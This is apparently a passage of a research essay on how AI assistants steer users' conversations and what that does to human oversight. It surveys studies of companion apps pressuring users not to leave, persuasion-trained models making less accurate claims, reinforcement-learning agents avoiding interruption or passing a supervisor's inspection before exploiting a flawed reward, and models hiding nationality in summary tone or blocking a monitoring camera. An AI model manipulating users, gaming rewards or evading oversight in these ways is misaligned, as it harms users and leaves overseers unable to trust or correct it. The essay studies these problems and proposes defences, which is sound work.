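The most detailed evidence on everyday steering comes from *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their conversation histories, as European privacy law allows, and donate them. They collected 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, containing 825,000 turns (a turn is one user message and ChatGPT's reply). Most donors probably wrote their messages without knowing researchers would read them, which is an advantage over logs from services that announce they are collecting data. But every donor had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample consists of committed users.

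Karnam and colleagues counted a steering attempt whenever ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for more information. They counted the user as following if the next message accepted the offer or supplied the information. GPT-4o applied these labels to multi-turn conversations. The definition of steering is broad enough that, in the tax example, asking which country the user lives in counts just as much as offering to plan a holiday with the refund.

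ChatGPT tried to steer users on 42.9% of turns. Users followed its suggestion on 18.3% of all turns and did not follow it on 24.6%, so about 43% of attempts succeeded. The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterward.

People followed ChatGPT's suggestions most often when they treated it as a companion. They followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of those conversations, compared with 34.4% when they used it as an assistant that carries out tasks and 25.3% when they used it as an adviser. In more than half of the adviser conversations, users received suggestions and followed none of them. Role-play and mental health made up two-thirds of companion use, while health and finance were the leading topics for advice. Following a suggestion may mean little in role-play. If ChatGPT asks whether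 the hero opens a door, the user's answer just continues the story. It is also hard to define a correct answer in role-play, so companion conversations are a poor place to look for steering toward accuracy.

The rise to almost 50% probably overstates how much users' behavior changed, because a conversation counts if the user follows even one suggestion. If users follow suggestions on 10% of turns, a four-turn conversation has a 34% chance of containing a followed suggestion, and an eight-turn conversation has a 57% chance. Conversations with steering did get longer after GPT-4o. Karnam and colleagues suggest that successful steering deepens conversations, but longer conversations also have more chances to be counted as steered.

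GPT-4o's steering labels are also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators' labels on 75% of the 262 turns checked. The paper also says that conversations without a steering attempt remained the majority throughout. This is hard to reconcile with nearly half of conversations containing a followed suggestion, since others contained only ignored ones. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

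### Did the new model cause the rise?

ChatGPT wrote the suggestions, so an increase in them at least partly reflects a change in its behavior. Another measure from the same logs supports this. The share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as saying it was glad, rose from 30% to around 60% after mid-2024, while the share of turns in which users addressed it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%.

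This increase could come from ChatGPT making more offers, without users becoming easier to lead. Suppose users always accept 43% of offers. If ChatGPT goes from making an offer on 20% of turns to 60%, the share of turns on which users follow an offer rises from about 9% to 26%. Testing whether the new model's suggestions were also more attractive would require comparing acceptance rates for similar requests before and after the release.

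Other things changed at about the same time. GPT-4o brought new voice features, and people treated ChatGPT as a companion on 35.2% of voice turns and 13.7% of other turns. Conversations with GPT-4o also included 186% more role-play and 52% less programming than those with GPT-3.5. People follow more in companion conversations, so a change in what they use ChatGPT for could raise the overall rate of following even if the model handled each topic as before.

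Speed may also matter. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyzed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. Visitors were about two percentage points less likely to ask a second question for each roughly 2.7-fold slowdown (one log unit) in the first answer. The effect is small, but it means a faster model could get longer conversations without suggesting anything.

Karnam and colleagues had no comparison group that kept the old model while others switched to the new one. Later changes to ChatGPT might offer a cleaner test. TechRadar's *ChatGPT* page reports that OpenAI took steps to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", and according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the default model introduced in May 2026 avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice. If conversations on the same topics became shorter or stayed closer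 to the opening question within days of such an update, the change in suggestions would be a likely cause, though an update usually changes other things too.

Some users would welcome that. In the OpenAI forum post *About follow up response generated for a question asked*, one person complained that ChatGPT's new topics interrupted their train of thought and made them scroll back to reread the answer. A log would record only whether this person took up the new topic, not what they had wanted to ask.

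### What users change by themselves

People might also learn what an assistant is good at and ask for more of it. Conversations would then move toward the assistant's strengths even if the assistant never made a suggestion.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, looked for signs that users learn a chatbot's strengths, using data from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. From the first quarter of their active days to the last, users narrowed the range of purposes and subjects they brought to the chatbot by about 10–30%, but the share of tasks it completed rose by only 0–2%. If users had narrowed their use by keeping the tasks that worked, completion should have risen more.

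However, that measure is weak because two human annotators agreed on whether a task was complete in only 62% of the samples they checked, and the model that labeled the full dataset tended to mark a conversation incomplete when the user had no definite task. The narrowing could also be habit.

Copilot's users as a group changed much more than individuals did. Simple lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute these shifts mainly to new users with different habits. The mix of tasks people bring to a chatbot can therefore change even when hardly any individual user does. If a chatbot writes well but does arithmetic badly, accountants may leave while writers stay, which would improve its average answer without the chatbot steering anyone.

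The same caution applies to the ChatGPT histories, since some donors started later than others. But the donors' topics became more diverse after GPT-4o. The samples differ, and heavy users who donate years of conversations may be unusually ready to find new uses.

A new model can also prompt people to experiment. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 users of a free chatbot service with public logs. People settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within three to five conversations but kept bringing new kinds of tasks. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing departed from its recent pattern by about as much as phrasing varies when people first start. These users chose to switch, so they may already have been inclined to experiment. Still, some of the change in user behavior after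 a model's release may come from people exploring the model, regardless of what it suggests.

### An assistant that asks before it answers

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing which assistant people use. Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025) used prompting and reinforcement learning to make a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that asks for missing details about a health question. In their main experiment, 130 people in the United States discussed a health question of their own with this version and with the unmodified Gemini, in random order and without knowing which was which.

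The context-seeking assistant asked a specific clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. People mostly answered the context-seeking assistant's questions, for instance by describing a rash in more detail. With ordinary Gemini, they more often asked it to expand on something, moved to another topic or stopped earlier.

This is steering in the full sense, because the assistant's questions changed what it learned next. The conversations also became longer, averaging 4.5 turns instead of 3.7, but the increase came from people who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, whose conversations averaged 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. Conversations about other health questions, such as how to plan a diet, were shorter, though that difference could be chance. An assistant built to prolong every conversation would probably have lengthened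 those too.

Participants rated the context-seeking assistant as more helpful, more relevant and better at understanding their goals. But when they compared the two assistants directly, they had no clear preference about which had helped them more in achieving their goal or which they would use in the future. The new direction seems to have benefited users, at least in their own opinion.

It may also have made the model more accurate, though the experiment did not measure accuracy. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which language models identified medical conditions well from complete written scenarios, but did less than half as well when people acted out the same scenarios and had to supply the details themselves. By asking for those details, a model might steer the conversation toward a situation where it can answer well, which would also be what the user wants.

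However, other work they cite found that models do worse when information arrives over several turns than when they receive it all at once. In one test, instructing models to ask clarifying questions lowered their performance, so a patient might feel better understood but still get a worse answer.

The steering also depended on the page layout. In an earlier round with a different version, only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's questions. The assistant's answers were long, its questions appeared in varying places, and one participant thought the questions were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues later moved the answer to its own column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. They used this layout for the context-seeking assistant in the main experiment but not for ordinary Gemini, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two came from the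 model.

### Five days of advice

An assistant that remembers its users could tailor its suggestions to them, which might make them easier to steer. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested the effects of such personalization over five consecutive days. The 992 participants spent 15–20 minutes a day discussing an assigned topic about their relationships, such as setting boundaries, with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions. One had no information about them, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long survey they had completed beforehand.

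Personalization had no significant effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how deep or intimate they considered their conversations, how comfortable they felt asking chatbots for advice, or how much they regretted what they had shared. In a test of whether they would accept bad suggestions, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object and could adopt ideas from the AI, some of which were impossible. Those who had used a personalized chatbot accepted no more impossible ideas than the others did.

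The effects that did appear were mixed. After the first day, people with either personalized version were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one, but the gap between the survey-based version and the ordinary one then shrank. The rate at which people revealed personal facts grew faster when their chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The researchers treated these results as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of outcomes tested, so some may be due to chance.

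Most of the change came with repeated use of any version. Day by day, people felt closer to the chatbot, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking an AI chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these trends to repeated exposure. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, and the topic changed daily, so the design can't separate the effect of exposure from the effects of the topics or of answering the same survey five times.

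Growing trust and disclosure would benefit a company that wants people to return, but may or may not help someone trying to repair a friendship. The study did not measure whether the chatbot's advice worked or whether it improved. People rated the chatbot as more competent, but they can do so because it has become familiar.

The household-object task comes closest to filling the gap in the other studies, because the researchers knew which suggestions were bad and recorded which ones people accepted. In another exploratory result, people whose chatbot remembered them also accepted somewhat more of the plausible ideas. But accepting an idea did not lead to a new conversation, so the task measured how much people relied on suggestions, not whether the suggestions led them into different conversations.

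### When the user says goodbye

A user's aim and an assistant's next message conflict most clearly when the user wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

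De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows what they did after three of the replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
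| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea not to leave, because the companion exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| A remark that the companion has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

People stayed mainly out of curiosity or, briefly, anger, rather than enjoyment. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

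These replies worked against the user's stated aim and helped the company's engagement figures, though the company might still lose in the long run. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people the replies in an imagined conversation. The plea raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. With the "one more thing" reply it was 43, and the difference from 46 could be chance. That reply, the most effective tactic, was therefore also among the least resented, and a company that measured only time spent and cancellations would have little reason to remove it.

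The audit can't show where the behavior came from. Designers may have asked for it, training may have rewarded long sessions, or the models may have imitated clingy characters from fiction. Training on approval doesn't always produce this behavior, since the chatbot trained to attract "love" reactions began ending conversations too readily.

Attachment is also associated with longer conversations in more extreme cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer when a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write and receive such messages.

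### More persuasive and less accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people. Nineteen language models tried to change participants' minds about 707 political issues. Unlike the other studies, this one also checked whether what the models said was true, covering 466,769 of their claims.

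Training a model to persuade increased its effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and prompting it to use a particular strategy increased the effect by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less, as Akbulut and colleagues also note. The most successful methods led models to fill their messages with factual claims. When these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

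The steering in these experiments favored whoever had chosen the position, which was neither the user nor the model. The experiments show that a model can get better at changing people's views while the quality of its statements declines, so successful steering is not evidence that the conversation has reached a subject on which the model is reliable. They do not test whether a model would lead people toward subjects it knows well, because the researchers assigned the issue.

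### Randomizing the suggestion

None of these studies compared the quality of the answers people received after following a suggestion with the quality of those they received after ignoring one. Even that comparison would not show whether suggestions help, because people choose which ones to follow. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice that came with poor reasons. If users generally follow the better suggestions, the answers they receive after following one will look good even if suggestions do harm overall. The same paper also cites a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported acting on an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships but were no better off for it.

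A better experiment would decide at random whether an answer ends with a suggestion. Before the conversation, users would write down what they want to achieve. The assistant would prepare a suggestion after every answer, but users would see it only half the time. Experts who don't know which group a conversation belongs to would grade the next answer, and a day later the users would report whether they had achieved their original aim. The analysis would compare everyone who saw a suggestion, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not.

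Suppose that without suggestions, 70% of the next answers are correct and 60% of users achieve their aim. With suggestions, 40% of users follow. Their next answers are correct 90% of the time, but only 45% of them achieve their aim, while the other users do as well as before. The overall results are then

- correct answers: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%
- aims achieved: 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 60% = 54%

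The suggestions have moved people toward questions the assistant answers well and away from what they came for. An evaluation that graded only the answers would show an eight-point improvement. A context-seeking health assistant that works as its designers hope would raise both the answer scores and how often users get what they came for, while a companion that tries to keep users from leaving would lengthen the conversation and raise neither.

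Randomization also accounts for most of the other possible causes, since users who learn what the assistant does well, or who start exploring because the model is new, would be equally common in both groups. Over several months, though, the suggestions might teach people what to ask. The researchers could measure that by keeping each person in the same group throughout, then removing the suggestions for everyone and comparing what the two groups ask.

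Such a result would still leave open whether the assistant's suggestions depend on its own abilities, since letters might simply be a popular thing to offer after a tax question. Researchers could check this in the same way as with the robot's gripper. They could give one copy of the assistant a reliable calculator and an unreliable document search, give another copy the reverse, and let each gain the same amount of experience with its tools. Both copies would then help users with the same question and the same aim. If the first copy starts offering to work out the tax owed and the second starts offering to look up the relevant rule, the assistant's abilities are influencing where it takes the conversation.

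## What does steering do to human oversight?

People who oversee an agent learn only from situations that occur. If the agent steers away from hard situations, overseers see fewer errors even if it handles those situations no better than before. An agent can also steer away from situations where people would stop or correct it. Whether training encourages such steering depends on the details of the learning rule.

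### Fewer errors from an agent that is no better

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 of an assistant's answers each month. The assistant gets 20% of hard cases and 1% of easy ones wrong, and 30% of the cases are hard. Reviewers find 60 errors in the 300 hard cases and about 7 in the 700 easy ones. After an update, only 3% of the cases are hard. Reviewers now find 6 errors in 30 hard cases and about 10 in 970 easy ones. The total drops from 67 to 16, although the assistant is no better at either kind of case.

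The total would have dropped even if the update had made the assistant worse. If the error rate in hard cases had been 40%, reviewers would have found 12 errors there and about 22 altogether, a third of the original number.

Reporting hard and easy cases separately corrects the misleading average, but it can't make up for having too few hard cases. With 60 errors in 300 hard cases, the true error rate is probably between 16% and 25%, but with 6 errors in 30, it could plausibly be between 10% and 37%. Rare faults are especially hard to find in a small sample. A fault that affects one hard case in a hundred has a 95% chance of appearing in 300 hard cases, but only a 26% chance in 30.

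The error count also doesn't show where the other 270 hard cases went. Experts may be handling them, which would be good for everyone, or the assistant may have persuaded users to ask something else.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

Overseers also intervene, and an agent can learn from their interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, so the robot has reason to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. If it does stay inside, its overseers also stop learning how well it works outdoors.

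Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior, not as part of the task. The learning rule then determines whether the agent avoids interruptions. Sarsa lowers its value estimates for states that lead to forced actions, as it did for states near the cliff because of random moves, while Q-learning leaves forced actions out of its estimates.

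The paper illustrates this with an agent that gives each reward half the weight of the one before. The agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 on every step, which is worth 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. It can instead earn 1 and move to a second state, where it earns 1 again unless an operator forces it to take an action that earns nothing. If nobody interferes, moving is worth 2. If the operator interferes at least half the time, moving is worth at most

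1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

where the final 0.5 is the most that all later steps can add. Sarsa therefore learns to stay put, out of the operator's reach, while Q-learning still values the move at 2 and makes it.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it before. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite environments where the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. For the agent to keep trying every action, interruptions can't be certain from the start, though their probability can approach 1. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but it becomes so if it updates its values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

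These proofs cover repeated, unannounced interruptions of a single learner. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled shutdowns may require a different solution, since a robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for it. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the result doesn't carry over to several agents learning side by side, because they may associate interruptions with particular states and avoid those states. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe. Leike and colleagues classify both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

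### Ignoring the supervisor, avoiding the supervisor and passing inspection

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to any case where the action an agent carries out differs from the one its policy chose. The cause could be a supervisor, a damaged motor or a safety rule that blocks certain moves. An agent can reduce changes to its actions by moving to states where they happen less often, or by changing its policy to avoid triggering them.

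In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it gets the option it did not choose. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit. In simulation, the agent earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In the real task, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

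Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm learned the same policy in all of its runs. "Virtual Sarsa" is their version of Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa. Evolution strategies, the fourth method, try variations of a whole policy and favor those with the highest total reward. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs above.

| Learning method | Task chosen | Behavior in simulation | Behavior in the real task | Average reward |
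|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor, who catches them every time they enter the real task. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for overrides in later steps but not for how its current choice might trigger one, so it goes where nobody checks. Evolution strategies optimize only total reward and find a policy that passes the supervisor's inspection and then exploits the flaw.

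Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably the best ones to have, because their repeated failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. With ordinary Sarsa, the supervisor has few real attempts to learn from, and the policy from evolution strategies produces a clean but misleading record.

These results also refine the explanation of the whisky experiment. Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently there because their updates use different next actions. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy, but that can't explain it, because virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

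Ignoring modified actions is not always desirable. In simplified versions of two of Leike and colleagues' tasks, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank whisky that made them stumble, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can sometimes get both behaviors right by choosing what to record. If the designer logs the move a drunk agent intended instead of the one it made, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The designer can still log the supervisor's overrides as the agent's own actions, so that Q-learning ignores the overrides.

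All of this concerns what learning rules converge to in small environments, so it doesn't establish what a language model would do if it could reason about its supervisors.

### Is staying with the familiar a form of caution?

An agent that stays in situations where people have tested it might be doing what they want. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many safety failures occur because an AI system meets conditions that differ from those in its training, and that training can't cover every condition. Suppose a coffee-making robot trained on uncluttered counters finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut thinks such an agent should recognize that it is uncertain and ask for help or take a safe action, such as doing nothing.

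Plaut and collaborators tested this on CoinRun, where an agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of a level ran past the coin when it was elsewhere. At each step, the agent could continue or hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. They compared several rules for when to ask for help by measuring how much reward the agent and mentor earned when the agent asked in a given share of levels.

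The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asks when its policy gives no action a high enough probability. Under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, so it asks more often in longer levels. If that probability is 1%, the agent asks at least once in 39% of 50-step levels and 99% of 500-step levels. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suggests this is because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those methods usually have to detect.

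Even the best rules had only moderate success. Asking the mentor for help after a long time works in CoinRun because running past the coin does no damage, so the mentor can still finish the level. Asking that late would not help if the agent had already broken the vase.

Plaut also describes an experiment in which researchers told language-model agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm from their actions. In the tasks tested, this instruction raised safety by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, on scales from 0 to 3.

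An agent that avoids hard cases out of caution may protect users but leave overseers unsure how well it would handle those cases. Suppose the company's assistant now refers the 270 missing hard cases to experts. The company has a record of each case and the expert's answer, but it doesn't know how often the assistant would have been wrong. If the assistant also drafts an answer before each referral, and the experts grade the drafts, they should find about 54 errors. Adding the 6 errors in the remaining hard cases gives the original total of 60, and no user has to rely on the drafts.

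If an assistant steers users away from hard questions before they ask them, there is no case to record. Quitting gives overseers more information than this avoidance, but less than a recorded request for help. Overseers can see from a logged refusal which request the assistant declined, but not what a good answer would have been. Asking for help is no more informative than avoidance if nobody keeps a record of the request.

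Even a complete log of an agent's requests for help can be hard to interpret. Plaut and collaborators proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help on a share of steps that falls toward zero. An agent may therefore ask less because it has improved or because it has learned to avoid hard cases, and a company could mistake the second for the first.

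Training can also distort an agent's requests for help. If each request lowers the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid asking. If the agent is credited with the mentor's successes, a learner like Sarsa could come to prefer situations in which the mentor takes over. Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, and proposes the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent afterward.

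### Scoring an agent as if it had not changed people

Designers can also try to remove the reward for steering. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Their training method gives the agent nothing to gain by changing those beliefs, so designers don't have to decide which ones are desirable.

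Let Z(a) be how the delicate state develops after action a, and let U be the resulting reward. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximizes U(a, Z(a)). A path-specific objective maximizes

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The agent gets credit for its effects on the rest of the world, but the calculation assumes that the delicate state developed as it would have after the default action.

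The news app could earn more over four stories by turning a science fan into a sports fan. A path-specific objective scores all four stories as if the reader were still a science fan, so each science story earns 0.6 points and each sports story earns nothing. Starting with a sports story then earns at most 1.8 points, against 2.4 for showing only science, so the app has no incentive to start with sports.

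A small test by Farquhar and colleagues shows that a path-specific agent can still respond to changes it did not intend. The agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, while the path-specific agent takes the long way and gives up the 9 extra points, as intended. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

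They also tested the method on the simulated news site, treating users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as something a good service may increase. During selection, they scored each recommender as if it had not altered those interests. They estimated how interests would otherwise have developed in three ways: simulating random recommendations, assuming a simple rule of change, and freezing interests at their starting values. Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

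The simulation includes some drift, so interests still changed under every method, even with random recommendations. Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if an agent that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say it seems hard to prove.

The method also requires designers to decide what is delicate, observe it and know what causes what. Beliefs are difficult to observe, and experiments alone generally can't identify the necessary effects over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues later objected that using the natural shifts reward means giving up on helping people change for the better, and the same objection applies to this method if designers treat preferences as delicate.

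The assistant's reviews are an easier case because the company knows the original mix of questions. If it treats that mix as the delicate state, it scores the assistant as if 30% of cases were still hard. The error rate is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7% both before and after the update. The assistant therefore gains nothing by making hard cases rarer.

### Approving a plan before seeing the result

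Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method that doesn't require designers to identify what the agent might manipulate. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs more than one step to earn a high reward through a plan its designers would not want. They consider it sensible to keep agents in well-understood environments for games and other structured tasks, but note that companies are building general-purpose agents for much less predictable settings.

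Under MONA, training on each action counts only

r = immediate reward + the overseer's approval

In MONA, the overseer bases approval of an action on how useful it seems likely to be later, without seeing what it leads to. If an assistant can get a better rating on the next question by changing the subject now, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the change of subject some credit for that later rating. MONA doesn't, so training reinforces the change only if it earns an immediate reward or the overseer approves of it. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer recognizes each step as useful.

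Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback in each comparison.

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so it scored well while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better.
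- A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the summary's tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
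- In a grid, a camera ended the episode when it saw a box fall into a hole. An agent with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The camera task comes closest to steering away from oversight, because the agent creates a situation in which nobody can see what it does next. Monitoring alone doesn't explain the loan result, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid nationality in the tone. They think the original model already tended not to mention it.

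MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the plan's value. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move in their second game that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures they thought people could still detect and correct.

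The method also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step, for example by flattering a user or writing a program that contains the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues cite an older objection by Richard Ngo that a model may learn to plan ahead even if training doesn't reward planning.

The approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. But overseers who predict consequences without observing them need to understand the situation. If they have seen few hard cases, they may approve the wrong steps.

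*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a less reliable overseer in the camera task. In the original researchers' released results for a neural-network agent, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training. After MONA training with ideal approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath replaced the ideal approval with predictions from a trained classifier. The best version also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps and the original experiments used about a million. The result therefore doesn't show that learned approval fails, but the absence of cheating is also little evidence of safety, because the agent hardly did anything.

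### Recording what the agent did not do

Overseers can keep better records without changing how they train the agent. Suppose the assistant's 1,000 users still arrive with 300 hard questions, and it redirects 270 of those to easier ones. If overseers log opening requests, they can see all 300 hard questions and what happened to the 270 that were redirected, instead of only the 30 that the assistant finally answered.

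For this to work, the company has to classify each request before the assistant replies and use the same classification after every update. It can then record whether the assistant answered, declined, asked for help, ended the conversation or changed the subject. It should also record whether users got the help they wanted, since a clarifying question can redirect a conversation and still be useful.

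An opening request may reflect earlier steering, because people learn what an assistant will discuss. To detect this, the company could randomly assign users to the old or new version for several months and compare what each group asks at the start of later conversations. If hard requests become rarer only among users of the new version, the update is the likely cause. Detecting a small change requires a large sample. If the share of hard requests fell from 30% to 27%, the drop could easily be chance with 1,000 requests per group, but would be very unlikely to be chance with 10,000.

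These records are most useful if they aren't part of the agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. If a company penalized every logged refusal, the agent might refuse less often and change the subject more. Similarly, the filter in Williams and colleagues' experiment led to a chatbot that talked users out of booking.

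## Can fixed scenarios show how an agent will behave in situations it helps to choose?

A company can log what its assistant avoids only once the assistant has users. Before release, developers rely heavily on fixed scenarios, which are tests where someone writes the starting situation, and often the whole history, in advance. These tests can measure how often an agent fails in a given situation, but not how often it will get into that situation. When the test is a conversation, the measured failure rate can also be wrong, because the history may contain replies the agent would never have written.

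### A reversal between the test and real use

Let d(s) be the share of time an agent in use spends in situation s (its state-visitation distribution), and let f(s) be its failure rate there. Its overall failure rate in use is

F = Σₛ d(s) × f(s)

A fixed test replaces d(s) with the mix of situations its designers chose. If agents steer their own situations, no single mix is right for all of them. Suppose a developer compares two agents on a test split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar situations.

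| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in familiar situations | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate in unfamiliar situations | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate on the test | 10.5% | 6% |
| Share of time in familiar situations in use | 95% | 50% |
| Failure rate in use | 1.95% | 6% |

Y does better on the test, but X fails less than a third as often in use. X fails less often than Y as long as it spends less than about 26% of its time in unfamiliar situations.

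This doesn't make X the better choice, since X may be talking users out of what they came for. If a new product leads all users to ask unfamiliar questions, Y will fail half as often as X. The test correctly measured how the agents compare when they face the same situations, but the developer would be wrong to treat its result as a forecast of how they will compare in use.

A test can also go wrong within a single kind of situation. Write w(s) for the share of the test that situation s takes up, g(s) for the failure rate the test measures there, and T for the overall test result. Then

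F − T = Σₛ [d(s) − w(s)] × g(s) + Σₛ d(s) × [f(s) − g(s)]

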